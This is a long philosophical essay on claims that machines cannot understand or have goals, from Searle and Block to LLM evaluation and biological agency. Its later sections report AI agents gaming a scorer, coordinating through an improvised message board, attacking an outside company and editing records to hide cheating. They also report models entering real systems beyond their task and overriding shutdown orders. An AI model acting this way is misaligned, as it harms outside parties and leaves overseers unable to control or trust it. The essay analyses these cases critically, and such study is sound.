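1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs the program comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough.

Searle did not think that understanding was unique to humans. He thought dogs and apes had mental states, and he called the brain a machine. He also allowed that people might one day build a thinking machine from other materials, if it had the brain's power to cause understanding. But he argued that no program could, even in principle, supply this power by itself, whatever computer ran it.

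According to the systems reply, a common answer to Searle, he is only a part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

John McCarthy, the AI pioneer whom Dreyfus had criticised, compared this to Jekyll and Hyde in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). Mr Hyde carries out a process in his head, and that process is Dr Jekyll, who might understand Chinese even though Hyde doesn't. The philosopher David Cole later made a similar point by imagining that someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers wouldn't be Searle's height or what he ate. If anyone in there understands Chinese, it isn't Searle,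 so his ignorance is not evidence that nobody does.

I think this is the best reply because it shows that the first step requires too much. A defender of AI only has to hold that running the program produces understanding somewhere, not necessarily in the person turning the pages. But the reply doesn't show that there is any understanding in the room. Searle reasonably complained that his opponents assumed there was.

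The story also makes the program seem much smaller than it would be. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one fragment of a word. Doing one operation a second without sleep, Searle would need more than 6,000 years per fragment. People's intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not be a reliable guide to such a process.

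Proponents of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, and propose putting it in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols connect to real hamburgers. Searle answered that he could do the computer's job there too. Some of the symbols he received would come from a camera, and some of those he sent out would move the robot's legs, but he wouldn't know it. His answer has the same weakness as before, because he again looks for the understanding in the man inside.

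### A machine with every answer written down

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that is easier to judge. A large team of programmers writes down every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible. Each time a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line.

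Block's imagined machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of its programmers would have thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose games look brilliant until someone finds out how he does it.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it, but he doesn't require the system to work as people do. He writes that if Martians thought by quite different methods, calling them unintelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes Block's argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, counts against it.

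Nobody could build Block's machine. He supposes, for illustration, that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation takes 100 of them. The number of possible conversations is then

$$\left(10^{15}\right)^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a definition, the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly.

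That's fair, but it limits what the example can show about real machines. A language model fits on a few disks and gives sensible replies to questions that nobody has asked before, so it can't be looking up all its answers. It must have a more general way of producing them, and researchers can investigate how general it is.

### Behaviour, competence and experience

"It only imitates understanding" can mean several things. A critic may deny that the machine performs well, for example because it gives silly answers. A critic may accept that it performs well but deny that any general competence produces its answers, as with Block's machine. Or a critic may accept the competence too but deny that the machine has conscious experience.

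Tests of ability can settle disputes about behaviour, and they can go a long way towards settling disputes about competence, if researchers vary the questions enough. They can't settle whether a machine is conscious, since a critic can always say that an unconscious machine would have given the same answers. Searle grants the behaviour from the start, so no test score could refute him. For the same reason, his argument doesn't predict that a machine will fail at anything. (Whether a machine would need to be conscious to be dangerous is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

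In 1980 Searle wrote mainly about understanding, but in 2010 he said he had shown that running a program is not enough for consciousness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone could hold that a program can create understanding without creating consciousness.

The objection from consciousness is therefore hard to answer and hard to support. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt to make progress. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues used the leading scientific theories of consciousness to draw up a list of features that researchers can look for in a machine. According to one theory, for example, a conscious mind has a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents to the mind's specialised parts. Butlin's team found no AI system that was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical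 barrier to building one. Work from 2026 found a small part of a language model's internal activity that seems to act as a bottleneck of this kind.

The method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, which Searle denied. In a familiar argument for this assumption, a surgeon replaces a patient's damaged neurons one at a time with silicon parts that do the same job. It is hard to name the point at which the patient would stop being conscious, but also hard to prove that no such point exists. Asking a model whether it is conscious doesn't help much, because it learned language from people who say they are conscious.

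Some arguments about understanding do lead to predictions. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the islanders' messages until it can impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but when an islander asks for help fighting off a bear, it has nothing useful to offer, because it has never had access to the world the words are about. Language models now give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could answer that the models have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had only two people's chatter. But if the octopus failed because it had read too little, its failure doesn't support their claim that no amount of text is enough.

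In a 2022 survey, researchers who work on language processing were about evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Failing a test in spite of having the ability

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do under suitable conditions, from performance, what they do on a given test. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think that people who test language models watch for models that pass without having the ability but overlook models that have the ability and fail for other reasons. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the ability.

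A researcher can test a model's grammar by showing it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asking which is better, or by checking which sentence the model gives a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that models often do better when their probabilities are checked directly. Answering a question about grammar is an extra task, and a model may fail at it while still tracking the grammar correctly.

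Too little computation can also hide an ability. An experimental model had to fill in the missing word or phrase in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ___ "were too big". When the model could take only a few internal steps, it favoured "jars". With more steps, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

A model's defenders could explain away any failure this way. Such an excuse is credible only if the model succeeds once the supposed obstacle is removed. The following cases are useful because people tried removing it.

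Some linguists think the ability to handle phrases inside phrases gives human language its power. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) calls this ability "possibly uniquely human". The same research group (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues) then tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They used sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red" and checked at each verb whether the model gave a higher probability to the correct form ("holds") or the wrong one ("hold").

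The largest model was nearly perfect on these. The researchers then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red". When a singular noun came between two plural ones, all the models chose the wrong inner verb more than half the time, which is worse than guessing. People in the group's earlier study also found such sentences hard, but did better than chance.

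Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, noticed that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, larger models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. He also reanalyzed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first. Lampinen's models were much bigger than GPT-2, so the examples may not account for all of the improvement. The original finding about GPT-2 is still valid, but it no longer supports the idea that only humans have this ability.

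In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?" Most people answer ijl. The researchers took the results as evidence that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

The alphabet appears in order all over the internet, so the model might just have been continuing familiar sequences. A critical comment, *Response* (2023), therefore gave GPT-3 a made-up alphabet that begins

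x y l k w b f z t n

In a reordered alphabet where k follows l and z follows f, if xyl changes to xyk, then wbf should change to wbz. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave similar problems to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models did much worse than with the normal alphabet, while people did about equally well with both. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to reason by analogy was less general than people's.

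Webb and colleagues attributed the models' failures to trouble with counting. To solve such a puzzle, a model has to work out where each letter comes in the new alphabet. People can look back at the page to do this, but the models of the time were bad at keeping count in a list. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run small programs that it could use to count. It then did about as well as people. Without the programs, it did as badly as the critics had found.

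The critics had anticipated part of this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes checks that asked the models for the next letter in a made-up alphabet. They were usually right, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the alphabet. But a puzzle can require several such steps, sometimes two letters at a time, and a model that is usually right on one step can still get another wrong. On balance, the experiment with programs favours Webb and colleagues, at least about GPT-4, because it removed the obstacle they had named and the failure mostly went away. But *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), which tests newer models on a scrambled alphabet, still describes the question as open.

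**Long puzzles.** In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models were given steadily harder puzzles that a program can check move by move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.

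The models did well up to a point and then failed completely. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the correct method didn't help. Many readers took this as proof that the models weren't really reasoning.

But a sudden collapse is also what one would expect from a system that knows the method and occasionally slips. Suppose it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake:

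| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | practically zero |

Alex Lawsen wrote a reply, partly as a joke, and listed the model Claude as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the largest puzzles needed longer answers than the models could give. When he asked instead for a program to print the moves for 15 disks, models could write one. He also found that another of Apple's puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve those versions.

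Lawsen's reply contained mistakes, and it doesn't explain all the results. One model in Apple's tests solved Hanoi puzzles with 31 moves almost every time but failed a solvable river puzzle that needed only 11, so length can't have been the only problem. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few river puzzles of that size in training. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests later in 2025, models still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they worked in stages. They solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had solutions.

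The Apple paper found a real weakness: the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure without making a mistake. It didn't show that their reasoning was an illusion. Whether writing a correct program counts as being able to solve the puzzle depends on what someone wants to know. A model that can run its own programs, as most can in 2026, will get the disks to the final peg.

### Having an ability that works differently

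The other error Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism". People make it when they accept that a model performs as well as humans but dismiss its ability because it works differently.

Their example is addition. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums wouldn't be competent, because it couldn't answer a sum outside the table. A model that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no human adds that way. This fits Block's view that the problem with his machine is its lack of a general method, not its being unlike a brain.

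Researchers can sometimes look inside a model to see whether it is only imitating understanding. In one experiment, a small network learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position, which shows that it was using something like an internal board.

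At first the researchers needed a complicated method to read the board position from the network. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that a simple method worked if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white pieces. Anyone who insisted on describing the board the way humans do could have missed how simply the network represented it.

Evidence from inside a model doesn't always suggest understanding. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that some language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each handle a narrow pattern of numbers. This approach is more general than a table of sums but less general than the method children learn at school. The relevant objection is that it may fail on unfamiliar numbers, which anyone can test. It would be wrong to dismiss it just because it differs from the school method.

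One could argue that human thinking is the only standard available, because humans are the only clear example of a creature that thinks in language. Millière and Rathkopf accept that standard as a starting point. But if someone defines an ability so that only neurons can have it, computers lack it by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise.

### Passing a test without the ability

People wrongly attribute understanding to machines at least as often as they wrongly deny it. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock phrases. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

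Anthropomorphism has persisted as programs have improved. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a majority of a representative sample of Americans attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users did so more. Researchers anthropomorphize too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) identifies five human-centred assumptions in work on language models, including that models should reason in ordinary language and that tests designed for people are suitable for models.

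An examiner can test whether a person understands a rhyme scheme by asking only for its definition, because people who can define one can nearly always recognise one. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that this doesn't hold for language models. A model could correctly explain an ABAB rhyme and then fail to write one. They call this "Potemkin understanding", after the villages that were only façades. The model's correct definition is real performance, but it is much weaker evidence of competence than the same definition from a student.

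Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that a model's success can depend heavily on how likely the answer is as a piece of text. They gave GPT-4 messages in a simple code. It correctly decoded 51% of them when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, even though the code was equally easy in both cases. Expectations also affect how people read, which is why they miss typos, but the effect is smaller. Later reasoning models did far better, though they still did worse when the answer was unlikely.

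A model can also perform well with a badly wrong picture of the world. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on Manhattan taxi rides until the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied. It contained streets that couldn't exist, including flyovers across the city, and the models did badly when a ride involved a detour. An Othello network trained on random games passed a similar check, while one trained on championship games did not. Good players and taxi drivers use only a small share of the possible moves and routes, so a model that learns only from them can do well without learning the rest.

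High scores on public tests need interpretation, even apart from the problem of models having seen the questions in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that the scores reflect a mix of memorised material, real generalisation from examples, and reliance on familiar wording. All three can occur in the same model.

It is particularly easy to be fooled by a model's answers to moral questions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good answers about moral situations do not show that a model has moral understanding or concern. The Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested, for example, gave good written answers about everyday situations but behaved much worse when they controlled a robot. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar complaint about factual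 questions and asks for tests of how a model reaches its answer, such as whether it tracks its own uncertainty. This is reasonable, provided the tests don't require the model to do so the way humans do.

*ADAGE* (2026), which tests analogies in several languages, shows how easy it would be to underestimate or overestimate a model's ability to reason. Its multiple-choice questions use local material, such as proverbs. In Amharic, the best model scored 41.3%, where guessing would get 25%. But even large models tended to choose answers by their position in the list, and different models had trouble with different questions. This suggests that they didn't know enough Amharic to attempt the reasoning, so the low score is weak evidence that they can't reason by analogy. Their good results in Japanese don't prove much about their reasoning either, since their training data probably included many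 Japanese proverbs.

### Do people move the standard?

AI researchers have long complained that when a machine learns to do something, people stop thinking it takes intelligence. In a related study, psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) sorted human traits into those that people think machines share, such as using logic or language, and those that people think are distinctively human, such as morality, personality and relationships. People who had read about advances in AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential to being human than did people who had not.

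This shows that news about machines can change what people value in themselves, but not that they were mistaken. If a person thought logic made humans special, a logical machine is a good reason to reconsider. The participants were also rating what is essential to being human, and people can change their minds about that without changing their view of what machines can do.

Kobe Millet and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test of bias by keeping the artwork the same and changing its label. Across four experiments with 1,708 participants in total, people liked an artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

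In six experiments with nearly 3,000 people, C. Blaine Horton and colleagues (2023) also found that people valued art less if they thought AI had made it, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked 1,634 people to tell poems by famous poets from imitations by ChatGPT. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment with 696 people, readers rated poems lower when told that AI wrote them, but overall they rated the AI poems above the human ones. Most of these readers knew little about poetry, and experts might have judged differently.

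It may be partly reasonable to judge a picture by who made it. People care whether a painting is a forgery, and parents don't rate their child's drawing by its brushwork. If creativity partly means the effort and intention behind a work, then who made it is relevant. But it would be odd to say that the same picture shows less skill with colour because of a label saying who made it.

The experiments give a reason to hide the labels when people judge machines' work, as Si and colleagues did with research ideas, but not to reject the claim that some ability is human-only. People can believe something because it flatters them and still be right. Turing suspected that his opponents wanted humans to be superior, but he answered their arguments anyway. Similarly, companies that sell language models have a motive to overrate them, but that doesn't prove the models can't reason.

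## The claim that machines cannot have goals of their own

Critics can accept that machines may become very capable and still deny that a machine would ever want anything. Michael Shermer and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that machines lack emotions and the urge to dominate. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that AI, like a toaster, is not alive and therefore wants nothing. Some theorists of biology hold that only organisms are agents, because they keep themselves in existence. People often confuse these arguments with the claim that machines lack conscious experience, which is not quite the same.

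### Emotions and the urge to dominate

Shermer gave his version of the claim in 2017, in the Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. He was responding to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine built to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Shermer says that a computer would need emotions to "want" to do this. He adds, citing the science writer Michael Chorost, that a machine that wants things must also live with rewards and punishments, including punishments from people when it behaves badly.

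Shermer also quotes Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that stories of AI disaster project a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker thinks a superhumanly intelligent machine could just as well solve problems without any desire to dominate. He's right that being good at solving problems doesn't require ambition. The human appetite for status has an evolutionary history that machines don't share, and it would be anthropomorphic to assume that they must have the same appetite.

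Häggström answered Shermer with the example of a heat-seeking missile. It feels no aggression, but it follows an aircraft, corrects its course when the aircraft turns, and destroys it. If wanting something requires emotions, then the missile doesn't want anything, but it is still dangerous to the pilot.

The missile shows that pursuing a harmful goal doesn't take emotion. It also refutes Andreessen, if he means that a lifeless thing can't pursue a target. But somebody built the missile to hit aircraft, and Pinker could reasonably ask why a machine would do harm if nobody had given it a harmful goal. The missile also can't choose a different goal, so it isn't a counterexample to the view that only organisms have goals of their own.

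A reply to Shermer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says that experts worry about a superintelligence whose goals don't match people's, not about alpha-male machines. Humans similarly threaten ant colonies without hating ants, because the two species have different uses for the same ground. The comparison shows how harm could occur without malice, but it assumes that the machine has goals, which proponents of the biological argument deny.

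### The biological argument

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, define agency as a system's ability to initiate actions from within its own boundaries, so that the effects come from its own internal dynamics. This doesn't take a mind or even a nervous system. A bacterium that swims towards food is an agent, so the claim has nothing to do with human uniqueness. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, develops the argument further. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

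1. General intelligence includes setting and adjusting one's own goals.
2. To have a goal, a system must want something, and to want something it must have needs.
3. An organism has needs because it exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself.
4. A program does not rebuild itself. People supply its hardware, its data and the target of its training.
5. So a program's goals are always somebody else's, and it is not an agent.
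6. So artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from the present kind of AI.

Jaeger's main example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by moving substances in and out through its membrane. The membrane and its pumps are made of these proteins and fats. Each part therefore depends on the others for its existence, an arrangement that biologists call organisational closure. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it lacks this closure because it doesn't make the wick it depends on.

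The cell also builds the machinery that reads its genes, using instructions in those same genes. A computer, by contrast, keeps software and hardware as separate as possible, so that the same machine can run any program. Jaeger doesn't think putting the program in a robot changes this, because somebody else still has to design the robot's sensors and motors. A program can sit on a disk for years, and its owner can delete and reload it without making it run any worse. He concludes that "an algorithm cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive". Andreessen makes nearly the same claim, but Jaeger gives a reason for it.

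Jaeger makes a stronger and a weaker version of this claim. In places he says that no purely algorithmic system can be a true agent, which would rule out every program anyone could write. Elsewhere he says only that such agency would require new materials and a new kind of computer, which nobody knows how to build. He expects that if AGI ever arrives, it will come from a biological laboratory.

The step from needs to wants is the weakest part of the argument. Plenty of goals have little to do with staying alive, and some conflict with it. Jaeger responds in a footnote that organisms that sacrifice themselves mostly do it for their relatives or their species, and that human suicide is a tragic exception. But a firefighter who dies rescuing a stranger was surely pursuing a goal of their own. The need to stay alive may explain how creatures first came to have goals without being a requirement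 for having them.

It also isn't clear that a program's goals are "somebody else's". An animal's hunger is its own, even though the animal didn't choose to feel hungry. Jaeger could answer that a programmer has a purpose in mind, whereas natural selection isn't a person and had none. That is a real difference, but it's hard to see why a goal should be any less a program's own because somebody intended it. Sheepdogs, for example, want to herd even though shepherds bred them to do it.

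Other writers reject the sharp line between organisms and everything else. Segall (2024), in a conversation with the biologist Richard Watson, calls biological organisation a matter of degree rather than kind, and admits that this position is somewhat unusual. Antikythera's *Survival* goes further and argues that life is computational, because anything that can build a copy of itself in an open-ended way must contain the equivalent of a general-purpose computer. Jaeger replies to such views that simulating a physical process on a computer doesn't make the process a computation. That seems right, but it doesn't show that an agent can't be a computation.

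Another argument by Roli and colleagues concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings offer it. A shoe is made for walking, but it can also hammer in a tent peg or hold a door open. They argue that nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, and conclude that no algorithm can discover new ones. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion has the same gap as Dreyfus's argument about rules, because a system that learns or searches only has to come across a use that works and doesn't need a complete list.

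### Judging agency by behaviour

AI researchers use the word "agent" much more loosely. In the textbook definition that Roli and colleagues contrast with their own, an AI agent is a program that turns information from sensors into actions, which would include the program in a digital thermostat.

A stricter definition can still rely on behaviour alone. A system pursues a goal to the extent that its actions lead to the same result from many starting points and it finds another route when the first is blocked. The psychologist William James illustrated this in 1890 by comparing Romeo with iron filings. Filings drawn straight towards a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in their way, whereas Romeo climbs a wall to reach Juliet.

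The two definitions often disagree:

| | Agent by the biological definition? | Pursues a goal by the behavioural definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Iron filings near a magnet | no | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes, in a simple way |
| Heat-seeking missile | no | yes, in a simple way |
| Language model working on a task for hours | no | yes, if it gets round obstacles |

Either definition is legitimate, as long as nobody switches between them mid-argument. The biological definition concerns where a system's goals come from and whether anything is at stake for the system itself. The behavioural definition concerns what the system will do when somebody obstructs it.

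Jaeger argues that programs lack agency in the biological sense. From this he concludes that an autonomous AI "running free outside its preconfigured computational environment" is extremely unlikely, and that programs will continue to rely on people to mediate their effects on the world. These conclusions are predictions about behaviour, and they don't follow from the fact that a program is not alive.

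### A goal that nobody wrote

Pinker's question was where a harmful goal would come from if nobody put it in. Part of the answer is that in reinforcement learning, engineers choose what to score and leave the choice of actions to training. A small example shows how a system can acquire an aim that the score doesn't mention. (The numbers are invented.)

A household robot gets one of three tasks each day. It scores 1 if it finishes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Its battery is half empty every morning, and it can start work at once or recharge first.

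| Task | Chance of finishing if it starts at once | Chance of finishing if it recharges first |
|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | 50% | 90% |
| Carry the post upstairs | 40% | 80% |
| Vacuum the hall | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 40% | 80% |

One adjustable number, x, determines the probability p that the robot recharges first:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

At the start x is 0, so the robot recharges first half the time. Each step of training changes x in the direction that raises the average score. With a step size of 1, the change is

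$$\Delta x = p\,(1-p)\,(0.8 - 0.4)$$

The first step adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1 to x, which raises p from 50% to 52.5%. After about 33 steps, the robot recharges first on 90% of days. (Real training has to estimate the averages from the robot's attempts, so its progress would be bumpier.)

Nobody told the robot to recharge, and its score doesn't include battery level. Recharging became common because it made success more likely. The three tasks have little in common except that they use power, and training on any one alone would have pushed x in the same direction. If the owner adds a fourth task, such as folding towels, the robot will probably recharge before that too.

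This is still more a habit than a goal. If someone moved the charger, the robot would drive to the empty spot, much like the filings pressed against the card. A system that can predict the results of its actions could instead look for the charger or another socket. It would then be pursuing electricity in the behavioural sense, though only as a means to something else.

Language models that work as agents already set themselves such intermediate goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an agent with a coding problem may decide to download software it needs without being told to. Usually the user would want this.

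Training can go wrong when the score differs from what people want. If a robot is scored on whether the hall looks clean on camera, it gets full marks for pushing the dust under the rug, and training makes it more likely to do so again. Engineers have run into many versions of this problem, which they call specification gaming or reward hacking. So a machine can acquire a harmful aim that nobody intended, even without an alpha male's psychology.

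### Omohundro's drives and their critics

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro generalised this kind of reasoning. He argued that a sufficiently advanced AI with almost any goal would tend to protect itself, keep its goal from changing, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, because all of these would help it achieve that goal. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would appear unless designers counteracted them. Omohundro therefore treats self-preservation as a result of having a goal, whereas Jaeger holds that a cell has goals because it must preserve itself.

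The argument works best for a system with an open-ended goal, a long time to pursue it and few restrictions on what it may do. The household robot gains nothing by recharging if its task is to switch off the lamp next to it, and a robot that waters plants has no use for a second house. Gathering resources also takes time and may lead people to step in.

In the mathematical version of the argument, as Summerfield and colleagues summarise it, gaining power gives the highest return on average over all theoretically possible reward functions, meaning all the ways of scoring what happens. This version shares a weakness with Bentley's use of the no-free-lunch theorem. Nobody would ever train a machine on most of those reward functions, so the average is poor evidence about the aims that real training produces.

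Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls a class of such scenarios logically incoherent. In the title's example, people build a machine to make them happy, and it forces them onto a dopamine drip. To do that, it would have to be clever enough to overpower everyone yet disregard all the evidence that this isn't what they meant. Loosemore thinks that a machine so unstable would most likely notice the flaw in its design and correct it. Pinker made a similar argument in a 2018 article that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He wrote that weighing conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence".

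Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply to Loosemore that a system can be stable while pursuing the wrong goal. They are right that this is possible, because knowing what somebody meant is different from acting on it. A tax adviser who exploits a loophole usually understands what the legislators intended. But Loosemore and Pinker are right that current AI is not much like a paperclip machine that takes its instructions literally. Language models learn a great deal about what people mean, and developers train them to act on it. Loosemore's argument is seriously weakened, however, if a model recognises what its makers want but does something else to get a better score.

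### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which tens of thousands of AI agents had to break into practice targets. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them, describes how the test went wrong in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

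OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. It had also accidentally given some of them impossible tasks, and many of these agents began looking for ways to cheat. One found that it could leave messages in a shared store of software, which nobody had designed for that purpose. About 1,200 agents ended up using this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent acted as a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others.

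Most of this effort went into finding a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing an agent on any task. About 700 agents went on to attack the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

These agents were pursuing a goal by the behavioural definition, since they looked for other routes when the intended one was closed. Knowing how the scorer worked was useful to them for nearly every task, as electricity was to the household robot. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, lists further reasons that agents gave for joining the attack, including gaining shared infrastructure and login credentials, which are resources in Omohundro's sense.

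The case also bears on several of the other arguments. Turning a software store into a message board is a new use for an old object, which Roli and colleagues thought only organisms could discover. Jaeger's prediction would have required a human to relay the attack to Hugging Face, but no human did. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, then joined it anyway, which Loosemore thought an intelligent system would be unlikely to do.

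The agents' behavior also counts against Shermer and Chorost's point about punishment. In their reasoning, the agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats. Many of them responded to this expected penalty by trying to alter the records to hide their cheating, instead of giving it up.

Pinker's view holds up better, because nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents wanted to rule anybody. They were trying to get a passing score, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In a progress report published in June, before the attack, METR (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks or to appear to have finished them. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

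In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it to them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account on a public website to continue its attack. The account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so the model looked for money to pay for the number. Nobody had asked for any of these steps, each of which was a means to another.

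The other models were less single-minded. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its surroundings were real, but it mostly carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company but assumed it was allowed to. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents, and no attempts to evade oversight. The company was judging its own product, and it has asked METR to investigate independently. If Anthropic's finding is correct, it fits Jaeger's claim that a program's goals come from outside. The organisations whose systems the models entered had no part in choosing those goals.

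### Reading motives into behaviour

Words such as "motive" and "looking for" are easy to use in these accounts, but Summerfield and colleagues warn against trusting them in a July 2025 paper. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and take the risks of AI seriously. Their paper compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its makers don't want, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

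A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. The facts could be explained by Nim making signs more or less at random until he got what he wanted.

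Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in studies of AI. In one test, models had to solve a series of mathematics problems and were told partway through to shut down. Some overrode the order, which people have cited as a sign of self-preservation, but a model given two conflicting instructions has to disobey one of them. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such as which dessert to recommend. If a model is inconsistent there too, the shutdown result is not evidence of a drive to survive.

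In another study, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes cheated. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though such moves could also be bad play.

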